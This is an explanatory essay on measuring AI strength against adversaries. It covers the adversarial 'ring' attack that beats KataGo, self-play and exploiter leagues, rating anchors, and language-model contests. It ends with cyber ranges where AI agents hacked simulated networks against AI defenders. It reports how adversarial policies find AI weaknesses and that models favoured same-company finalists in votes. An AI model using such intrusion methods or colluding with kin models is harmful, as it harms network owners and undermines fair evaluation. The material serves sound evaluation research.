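A failed search for weaknesses is more reassuring the more likely it was to find any that existed. Suppose you think it 90% likely that a system has a serious weakness, and your search finds such weaknesses half the time. If the search fails, the probability drops only to 82%. The same reasoning applies when attackers become less successful over the course of a system's training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive versions of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and the attackers won less against versions that had trained for longer. Solly probably got safer, but its weaknesses may also have become harder for that type of attacker to find.

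### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best-known case comes from Go, in which players take turns placing black and white stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, created by the programmer David Wu. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

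KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it uses the network to search through possible continuations. Search length is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo looks at. Even without search, this version of KataGo could compete with top professionals, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

The attacking program, or adversary, had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't look inside it. It started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a beginner would lose every game to a superhuman player, the researchers started with early versions of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo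 search longer.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the adversary was then ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found the same kind of exploit in their own Go program, and they noted that human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

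They repeated the attack on the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. In a Go Magic podcast conversation, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that a rule of thumb for judging whether a group will survive usually works but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them.

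The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. In 50-game tests at higher settings, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. If each player takes Black in half the games, the value of the game is 50%, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50 at 4,096 visits, and at least roughly 22 at ten million.

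Yet the adversary is bad at Go. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Rated only on its games against KataGo, it would be about 620 Elo points above the strongest program available.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. Humans who understood the idea did much better, and have since used it to beat both programs and several others.

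### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 of its games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring attack.

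Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. The third was a new Go program they built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The table includes the earlier results for comparison.

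| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
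| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack took 6% as much computation as KataGo's training. It works less well when KataGo searches for longer.

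After the arms race, KataGo rarely lost to adversaries it had already trained against, but an evaluator who tested only those would have wrongly judged it robust. The researchers trained a separate adversary without access to the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. This adversary found another kind of ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits. To a human, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle particular shapes without learning how to defend against rings in general.

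The vision transformer played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The type of network is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. One possible remedy, described in the next section, is to use training leagues that include agents built to find such weaknesses.

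The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the retrained ring attack on the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 65% at 4,096. The separately trained adversary also stopped improving at 4,096 visits, where it won 4%. But that 4% measures only how one adversary did with one budget. The ninth-round adversary, with about a quarter of the defended program's computation, still won 42% against the same program at sixteen times as many visits.

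Work on the problem has continued. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) mixes transformer layers with conventional ones to help a network use information from the whole board, and reports progress on ring positions. Its tests used the original ring adversary, and defending against an existing attack is easier than defending against new ones. KataGo switched to transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but the earlier vision transformer gives little reason to expect that a new type of network will fix the problem by itself.

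Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because the developers have added many examples by hand. He considers the underlying problem "still unsolved". Ring fights can combine so many features, such as the size of the ring and the number of groups involved, that some untrained combination will probably always remain.

### From a high rating to hard to beat

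A high rating does make some kinds of defeat less likely. Stronger programs generally have fewer weaknesses, or at least weaknesses that are harder to find. The ring attack's win rate against the 2022 KataGo fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search grew from 4,096 to ten million visits. When Timbers and colleagues gave their Go program more search, their learner took significantly longer to find an exploit.

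A very high rating shows only that a system is hard to beat for opponents like those it was rated against. KataGo earned its reputation against other programs and against humans trying to play good Go, and these opponents weren't looking for positions that only KataGo would misjudge. People used the program heavily for about three years after its release in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in that time. Millions of ordinary games can therefore reveal very little about what a determined search would find.

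A match in July 2026 shows how differently the two kinds of opponent fare. Shin Jinseo, the world's top human player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to *go lives*, a conversation with the Go teacher Nate Morse published by Lantz, he won mostly through ordinary skill, helped by knowing how KataGo plays. In the second game, for example, he had memorised a long opening sequence that KataGo apparently treated as too complicated for its opponent. The organisers had also left some of KataGo's settings for handicap games turned down. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by playing well, but a much weaker player using the ring attack had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. The versions and conditions differ, but not by enough to explain that gap.

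### Rare, expensive or illegal opponents

Defenders of ratings can reply that the worst opponent matters only in theory. Sometimes it is too rare for the system ever to meet, sometimes it is too hard to find, and sometimes the rules forbid what it does.

A weakness that rarely comes up does little harm as long as opponents have no reason to look for it. A Go program that people use to review their own games will rarely face the ring attack, and those people care about its average strength. Once someone has a motive to look, rarity offers little protection, because they need to find an attack only once. After Wang and colleagues published theirs, other people learned it and used it on programs that the researchers had never attacked.

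Whether an attack is worth its cost depends on what is at stake and how easily the attacker can practise. The ring adversary took 2,223 days of computation on one graphics processor, or about $53,000 at an assumed rental price of a dollar an hour. That is far too much to spend on winning a friendly game, but a small sum for an attack on a bank. The attacker also needs a frozen copy of the system to play against, so a developer can make the search more expensive by limiting access or changing the system often. In the nine-round arms race, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary that had beaten the previous version. However, attackers can practise on a similar public system and carry the idea over, as the human players did with Leela Zero.

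Exploitability calculations can also give the opponent more information than a real one would have. LBR is given how the poker program would bet with every possible hand, while a human opponent sees only the cards that are shown. A program with high exploitability could therefore lose heavily to a well-informed opponent, but it may still make money against everyone it meets.

The argument from rules works when something enforces the rules. The early-pass attack stopped working once KataGo's passing was restricted, and in a game with human scoring it might never have counted as a win. If a poker site allowed only pot-size and all-in bets, the program that lost 240 big blinds per 100 hands to unusual bet sizes would lose at most 9. But the ring attack uses only legal moves, so enforcing the rules wouldn't stop it. Outside games, an attacker breaking into a network isn't bound by the evaluator's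 idea of fair play, which matters when developers want to rule out dangerous behaviour.

The sensible response is to report exploitability together with the effort it took to exploit the system. Tseng and colleagues propose asking whether an opponent can make the system commit blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether the system can protect itself by thinking for longer. On the second question, an opponent trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the KataGo that went through the nine rounds beats it in 81% of games at 512 visits, and one trained with about 26% wins 42% at 65,536 visits. These figures are upper limits on the computation required, since a cleverer attacker might need less.

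## Measuring progress when the opponents improve too

Self-play means training or testing a system against current or past copies of itself. In the simplest version, a program adjusts the system until it beats its latest saved copy, saves the new version, and repeats. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in roughly this way. The method also seems to measure progress without a separate test, since each version has beaten the one before it.

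A copy of the system makes a good training partner because it is always about equally strong. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that, in games that Elo ratings describe well, a system learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent. Gaining 10 Elo points raises its win rate by 1.4 percentage points against an equal opponent, but by less than 0.1 percentage points against one rated 800 Elo points lower.

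Playing a system against a copy of itself doesn't measure its strength, because any system wins about half its games that way. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), a language-model agent won nearly 50% of its games against itself and 56.59% against a player that moved at random. It won 35.24% against a search program and 5.40% when that program searched for longer. Training through self-play still gave the agent its best average results against four other opponents.

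### Three upgrades back to the start

Matching each version against its predecessor works as a test of progress only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. In the 70% cycle of A, B and C, a self-play run can go from A to C to B and back to A, with each version beating the one before it.

If the developer rates each version as a new system and plays it only against its predecessor, every upgrade adds 147 points. After three upgrades the rating is about 440 points higher, which predicts that the newest version would beat the original in 93% of games. But the newest version is the same system as the original, so they would split their games evenly. Repeating the three upgrades would add another 440 points.

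Li and colleagues, who built the Xiangqi program JiangJun, report a cycle among three versions of an AlphaZero program from a single self-play run. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The paper's text names the wrong version for the last result, but only this reading gives the cycle it describes.) Each pair played at least 100 games. In 100 games between equal programs, a given program would score 54% or better about a quarter of the time, so the second result may be luck.

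### Forgetting, and playing the old versions again

A system can also lose skills. Suppose an early version of a StarCraft II program learns to stop an attack in the first minutes. If its later copies never attack early, training stops rewarding the defence, and a crude early attack may eventually beat the program again. Matches against the latest copy wouldn't reveal the loss.

The best measurements of forgetting come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which describes DeepMind's AlphaStar program. The researchers trained agents against four different mixes of opponents, in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races, the Protoss, and rated them against a separate set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions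 and averaged this over the training run.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The first and last agents have almost the same rating, but the one that trained only against its latest version usually had at least one past version that beat it more than half the time. Playing all past versions equally, a method called fictitious self-play, prevented most of this forgetting but produced a much weaker agent for the same amount of training. It wastes many games on past versions that the agent already beats every time.

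AlphaStar's designers therefore chose past opponents by difficulty. The chance that agent A meets past player B is

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the candidates C, and f(x) = (1 − x)^p. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With p at 1, an agent that beats three past players in 90%, 60% and 30% of games meets them 8%, 33% and 58% of the time. For struggling agents the designers used f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength.

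Testing against all past versions would reveal the cycle in the earlier example. When the run returns to A, the new version wins 70% against B but only 30% against C. But the test can't reveal a weakness that no past version could exploit.

### Building a pool of opponents deliberately

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a method for training new opponents as well as keeping old ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

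1. Start with one strategy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play the strategies in the pool against one another and record the results in a payoff matrix.
3. Use the matrix to choose a mixture of opponents, for example a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture.
5. Add it to the pool and return to step 2.

In the example, PSRO starts with A and finds C, which beats it. The equilibrium of A and C is to always play C, so PSRO next adds B, which beats C. The equilibrium of all three is an even mixture, which none of them beats. Going back to A no longer counts as progress, and only something new that beats the mixture is worth adding.

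The mixture chosen in step 3 determines the kind of training. Putting all weight on the latest strategy gives something close to ordinary self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. With equilibrium weights and perfect best responses, the procedure always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to add every possible strategy first. This guarantee doesn't extend to large games, where best responses can only be approximated.

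Lanctot and colleagues also warn that agents overfit to the opponents they train with. An agent may look skilled with its usual partners but do badly with equally good agents from another training run, and the researchers found that this got worse when agents could see less of their surroundings. Training against equilibrium opponents doesn't solve the problem, because the new strategy gets no practice in situations those opponents avoid. The researchers compromise by giving every strategy in the pool at least a small weight.

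The payoff matrix also takes much more computation to fill in as the number of players grows. With ten strategies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and ten million for seven.

### Comparing whole pools

If no single version is best, a developer can ask whether the whole collection has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure called relative population performance. One player picks a system from pool P, the other picks one from pool Q, and both choose their mixtures as well as possible. The measure is the expected result:

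v(P, Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ · qⱼ · Aᵢⱼ

Here p and q are the equilibrium weights, and Aᵢⱼ is the result of system i against system j, where zero means an even match. If skill is transitive, the formula compares only the best system in each pool.

The measure exposes the false progress in the example. The table gives results in percentage points above an even score, first for each new version against the last, then for all the versions found so far against all those found before the upgrade:

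| Upgrade | New version against the last | New pool against the old pool |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | +20 | +20 |
| C to B | +20 | +7 |
| B to A | +20 | 0 |

Unlike the second A, B adds something to the pool, because a player who can mix B with C has an advantage over one who has only A and C.

Balduzzi and colleagues used this measure to compare training methods on Blotto, a game about dividing troops, and a related game in which players compete for customers. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final agent. It did better when they kept all its versions as a pool, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed PSRO with equilibrium weights, so much of its apparent weakness in that game came from discarding old versions. The best method in both games trained each useful agent only against opponents it already beat or tied, which made the pool more varied.

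JiangJun combines PSRO with AlphaZero-style search. Li and colleagues report that its relative population performance rose sharply at first and then stayed above zero, except at 13,000 and 14,000 training steps. A pool that only adds agents can't score below zero against its former self, so a score of zero or more would be weak evidence of progress. JiangJun's pool drops its least useful agent when it adds a new one, so its positive scores are somewhat better evidence. After about 115,000 steps, the equilibrium put most of its weight on JiangJun's latest agent. For the AlphaZero program, it spread the weight almost evenly over many versions, as you would expect if they were cycling or had stopped improving.

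The measure can also miss differences between pools. Suppose two pools each contain three systems that beat one another in a cycle, 95% of the time in the first pool and 70% in the second. The pools may only break even against each other, because each has a strategy that is hard to beat, which is to use its three systems equally often. The first pool would still win more against an opponent that always plays the same way.

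A more serious problem is that both pools may lack the same strategy. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) makes a related criticism of methods that reward variety. How varied a pool looks depends on the opponents used to test it, and making it look more varied need not bring it closer to an equilibrium of the full game. The paper proposes measuring how much the pool's best mixture would lose to whichever opponent in the full game does best against it. This extends exploitability from a single agent to a pool, and it is just as hard to calculate.

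### Weaknesses that every copy shares

In self-play, KataGo's opponent is a copy of itself, which can't exploit a mistake that it also fails to detect. This is probably why self-play never trained KataGo to stop the ring attack.

In StarCraft, good strategies can be hard to discover. An agent that fights well with ground units will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly, so training pushes it back to ground units. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this by starting from human games and penalising agents for straying too far from human play. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

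The designers also trained agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses. AlphaStar's league had twelve agents in training at once:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the intended product. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past exploiters and old versions they could no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. If one won less than 20% of its games, it spent half its time practising on older versions. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, an agent that had only imitated humans.
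- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After each saved copy, they had a 25% chance of a reset.

Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Nine of the twelve agents were there to produce opponents. All twelve had the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the total went to those nine.

In the simplified setting, the designers then added the exploiters one type at a time:

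| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The ratings understate the difference. As printed, the paper's Elo formula uses e where the usual one uses 10, so the 284-point gap between the first and last rows corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%, rather than the 84% the usual formula would give. Relative population performance, which the paper gives as a win rate, rises tenfold. Main agents trained without exploiters played decently on average, but other leagues could easily exploit them.

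The final payoff matrix contained about 3,000,000 three-player cycles that included at least one exploiter and in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 such cycles involved main agents alone. Main agents were a minority, but even if they had made up only a tenth of the league, the same rate of cycling would have produced about 3,000 cycles among them. Most exploiters specialized in one effective strategy, while the main agents had learned to handle many.

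Exploiters find only the weaknesses they can learn to exploit, though. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal and found that these exploiters were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's. The original exploiters had probably missed some of the weaknesses in AlphaStar's league.

### Opponents that training never met

A league's own results can't show how its agents would do against opponents outside the league, so evaluators also need held-out opponents, which the system never plays in training. KataGo's nine-round arms race showed that a system can handle the adversaries it has trained against and still lose to a new one.

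Vinyals and colleagues prepared 17 agents that each followed a particular human strategy, such as attacking early with cannons or building aircraft quickly. A strategy counted as beaten if a main agent won more than 80 of 160 games against the agent that followed it. The share of beaten strategies rose during training, while the main exploiters became less successful. Together these results are better evidence of progress than a rising rating within the league, although 17 known strategies can't represent those nobody has thought of.

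The designers also had AlphaStar play on the game's public server, where it placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played anonymously, so people couldn't study it and prepare a strategy against it. According to the paper, these games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform if people played it repeatedly.

A held-out opponent also loses its value with use. If developers keep choosing whichever version does best against the same 17 agents, they are in effect training against those agents.

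### Whether a contest can saturate

A fixed test saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is stronger. Murphy (2026) argues in *Agent Island* that a contest is unlikely to have this problem, since a new model can always beat the current leader.

The contest is based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven language models with random names talk in private, make speeches and vote to eliminate one player per round. After five rounds, the two survivors make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy ran 999 games among 49 models and fitted a skill λ to each, so that

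P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

where the sum runs over the seven players in the game. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two players. GPT-5.5, since superseded, came first with a skill of 5.64, well ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% that luck alone would give.

Murphy is right that the scale has no top score. If a model with a skill of 20 entered tomorrow, the contest would rank it first without any new questions. But a contest can no longer measure progress once players reach the limit of how well the game can be played. Jones (2021) found that the best programs for the board game Hex matched perfect play on small boards, so no stronger entrant is possible there. Murphy acknowledges that the leading models in Agent Island might similarly stop improving at the game and trade wins.

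A different kind of saturation affects every contest, even those with no known limit to skill. Ratings are relative, so they stay level if all the players improve at the same rate. A cyber test with an active defender has the same ambiguity, since a steady success rate may mean that attackers and defenders have both improved or that neither has.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that, within a broad range, a Hex program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of their games. If two evenly matched rivals both double their training computation three times, each should beat its former self in about eight of nine games, but they would still split their games with each other evenly, so their ratings could stay level despite the large improvement.

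### Anchors

An anchor is a fixed opponent or standard that ties relative ratings to an outside reference. Jones used perfect play as the anchor for the game Hex. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards of that size or smaller and set MoHex's rating to zero. Saved versions of the networks played one another to establish the gaps between their ratings, and only the strongest had to play MoHex. A rating of −500 therefore means 500 points below perfect play.

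Because the scale was fixed at one end, Jones could measure absolute progress. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points until a program's rating approached zero. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On boards larger than 9 by 9, where MoHex isn't perfect, the ratings would still rank the programs but would no longer show how far they were from perfect play.

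Few games have a perfect player to use as an anchor, so evaluators usually choose a fixed program, but results against it are informative only for systems of roughly similar strength. A version of AlphaStar that had only imitated humans beat StarCraft's "elite" built-in opponent in 96% of Protoss games. AlphaStar's agents at that stage ranked above about 84% of human players on average, and league training later took them past 99.8%. Testing against the built-in opponent would have shown almost none of that improvement, because the win rate could rise by only four more percentage points.

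An anchor that is too strong has the same drawback. A system rated 800 points below the anchor wins about 1 game in 100 against it. If the system improves by 100 points, enough to win 64% of games against its former self, it wins about 2 in 100 against the anchor.

Without an anchor, a high rating may mean only that the competition is weak. ARC Prize, an organisation that designs AI benchmarks, had language models play the video game Snake against each other in *SnakeBench*. OpenAI's o3-mini led with a rating of 1825, winning 155 matches and losing 21, but most of its opponents couldn't keep track of where their own snake was.

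A set of anchors with overlapping strengths covers a wider range, which is why Game Arena's designers used Stockfish at several settings. Old language models can also serve as anchors if their developers keep them available, because their weights don't change. Murphy dropped some persistently weak models from Agent Island's active pool, which saved money but removed possible anchors. Comparing systems through a long chain of anchors depends on rating gaps adding up, so the comparison between the first and last link is less reliable than any single step. Where skill is nontransitive, playing even a well-matched anchor shows only how well a system does against that anchor.

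### Opponents from the same company

All these methods are more informative when the opponents differ from one another, but language models may differ less than their number suggests. Murphy found that when the two finalists in an Agent Island game came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to cast their final vote for a finalist from their own company, after adjusting for how popular each company's finalists were overall (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8, from 3,601 voter-finalist combinations).

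The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's. Only the OpenAI figure was statistically clear on its own, so the order of the other three may be due to chance. The players had random names, so a voter couldn't tell from the name which company had made a finalist. Voters may have preferred arguments that sounded like their own, but Murphy didn't test the cause.

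A bias of this size could decide some games without explaining GPT-5.5's lead. If five voters otherwise chose between the finalists at random, one voter with a 15.7-point preference would raise the favoured finalist's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and two with the same preference would raise it to 62%. GPT-5.5, however, won more than three times as often as chance would predict. Models may also have avoided voting against related models in the earlier elimination votes, which Murphy's analysis doesn't cover.

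The result undermines the scoring formula, as Murphy concedes, because the formula assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever else is playing. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models, more than any other company, so its finalists were the most likely to face voters from the same company. The clone-proof ratings described earlier wouldn't correct this, because they stop an extra entrant from changing how the results are weighted, not from changing who wins.

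The 49 models came from only 12 companies, and models from one company may share training data and methods. If they also share weaknesses, 11 opponents from one company may test a system little more thoroughly than two or three would. This is a guess, because the votes show only that related models have similar preferences. An evaluator can check it by leaving out one company's models at a time and seeing whether the ranking of the others changes. Adding different kinds of opponents, such as search programs, people or purpose-built exploiters, would do more to uncover a weakness that all the language models share.

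## Cyber attack and defence

Researchers have three main ways to test how well an AI system can hack. They can give it puzzles or a simulated network that nobody is defending, add a defender to the network, or have two AI systems attack each other while each protects its own software.

Many published hacking scores come from tests on undefended targets. Beam's developers tested the model on 50 self-contained hacking puzzles from the security company Irregular. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they caution that such puzzles are at best a proxy for real operations, where the targets have active defenders.

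### Networks with nobody on guard

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking tests. In "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of that model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Two equally good versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The later version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

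Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberately weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this set-up is 74% to 100%.

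Of the two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results have three limitations. The safeguards were off, so the runs don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which weakens the evidence that it could have broken into the network without help. In a typical run, the model also worked for 15 hours without anyone responding.

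An attacker on an undefended network has no reason to avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzles that test separate skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, roughly the skill of avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. If these puzzles are a good guide, GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden. It also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

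Even a mediocre defender could greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and at each step a defender has a 10% chance of detecting the attacker and shutting it out. An attacker that never fails on the undefended network would complete all 32 steps only about 3% of the time, since 0.9³² is about 0.03. This is only an illustration, because real chances of detection vary from step to step and a good attacker would adapt. Tests on an undefended network can't be used to estimate those chances.

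### Adding a defender

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that useful assessments probably now need active defenders. It warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

An AI defender makes the test cheaper. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded. The defender was either another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini.

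The attacker started out knowing only where to enter the network, while the defender had a map of it, administrator passwords and access to the security monitoring. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider this imbalance realistic, since defenders usually know their own networks and attackers have to explore them.

The first set of tests used two networks from MHBench, an open-source platform, and each session lasted an hour. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured:

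| Defence | 6 computers | 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all computers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction reports that the share of flags captured fell from 100% to zero in both networks, but in the larger one the attacker had captured only two thirds of the flags without a defender. A single defender that controlled every computer cost between $1 and $7 per session and did as well as 30 separate defenders. A defender on a single computer achieved little because the attacker could use an equivalent computer next to it. In one configuration, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, probably by luck.

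The zeros overstate how well the defenders did. On the larger network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. This would keep intruders out, but a company could not operate that way. The test counted only captured flags, so the defenders were not penalised for cutting off legitimate users.

The researchers then used two professional training networks from the company CYBER RANGES, which also took part in the study. These networks are more complex and realistic than the MHBench ones, and the defender got a 30-minute head start. Here the score is the number of computers that the attacker fully controlled:

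| Network | Defender | Length of session | Computers taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5h 04m | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4h 11m | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12h 09m | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4h 45m | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | 48h over several sessions | all |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6h 53m | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4h 39m | 0 of 15 |

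On the company network, Claude Opus 4.6 delayed the attacker but didn't stop it. It changed passwords across the network but overlooked the monitoring system, which the attacker then used against it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured computers by 45%. Both figures use as their baseline the undefended session in which the attacker did better. In the other undefended session, some computers crashed and the attacker captured only six, the same number as in the defended session, so the delay is the more convincing result.

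On the network with two organisations, the attacker captured no computers when defenders were present, but the comparison with the undefended network is uneven. The attacker had about 48 hours to conquer the undefended network, whereas the researchers stopped the defended sessions after five to seven hours because the attacker was no longer making progress. In an undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, the attacker captured only three computers. The fairest comparison is therefore between three computers and none, or perhaps a few more than three if the undefended session had lasted as long as the defended ones.

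Still, there is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 made a difference there. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes, when the monitoring system had already raised 4,157 alerts, and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent six hours trying to get back in. An attacker that set off fewer alerts might have lasted longer, but one that had practised only on undefended networks would have had no reason to learn to avoid them.

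There is no such evidence for alias2-mini. It set up some of its protections on its own computer instead of the ones under attack, and it monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result mainly to security measures that were already in place. But those measures were also in place when the attacker took over the network with no defender present, so the short session may explain more of the difference.

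### Contests in which both sides attack and defend

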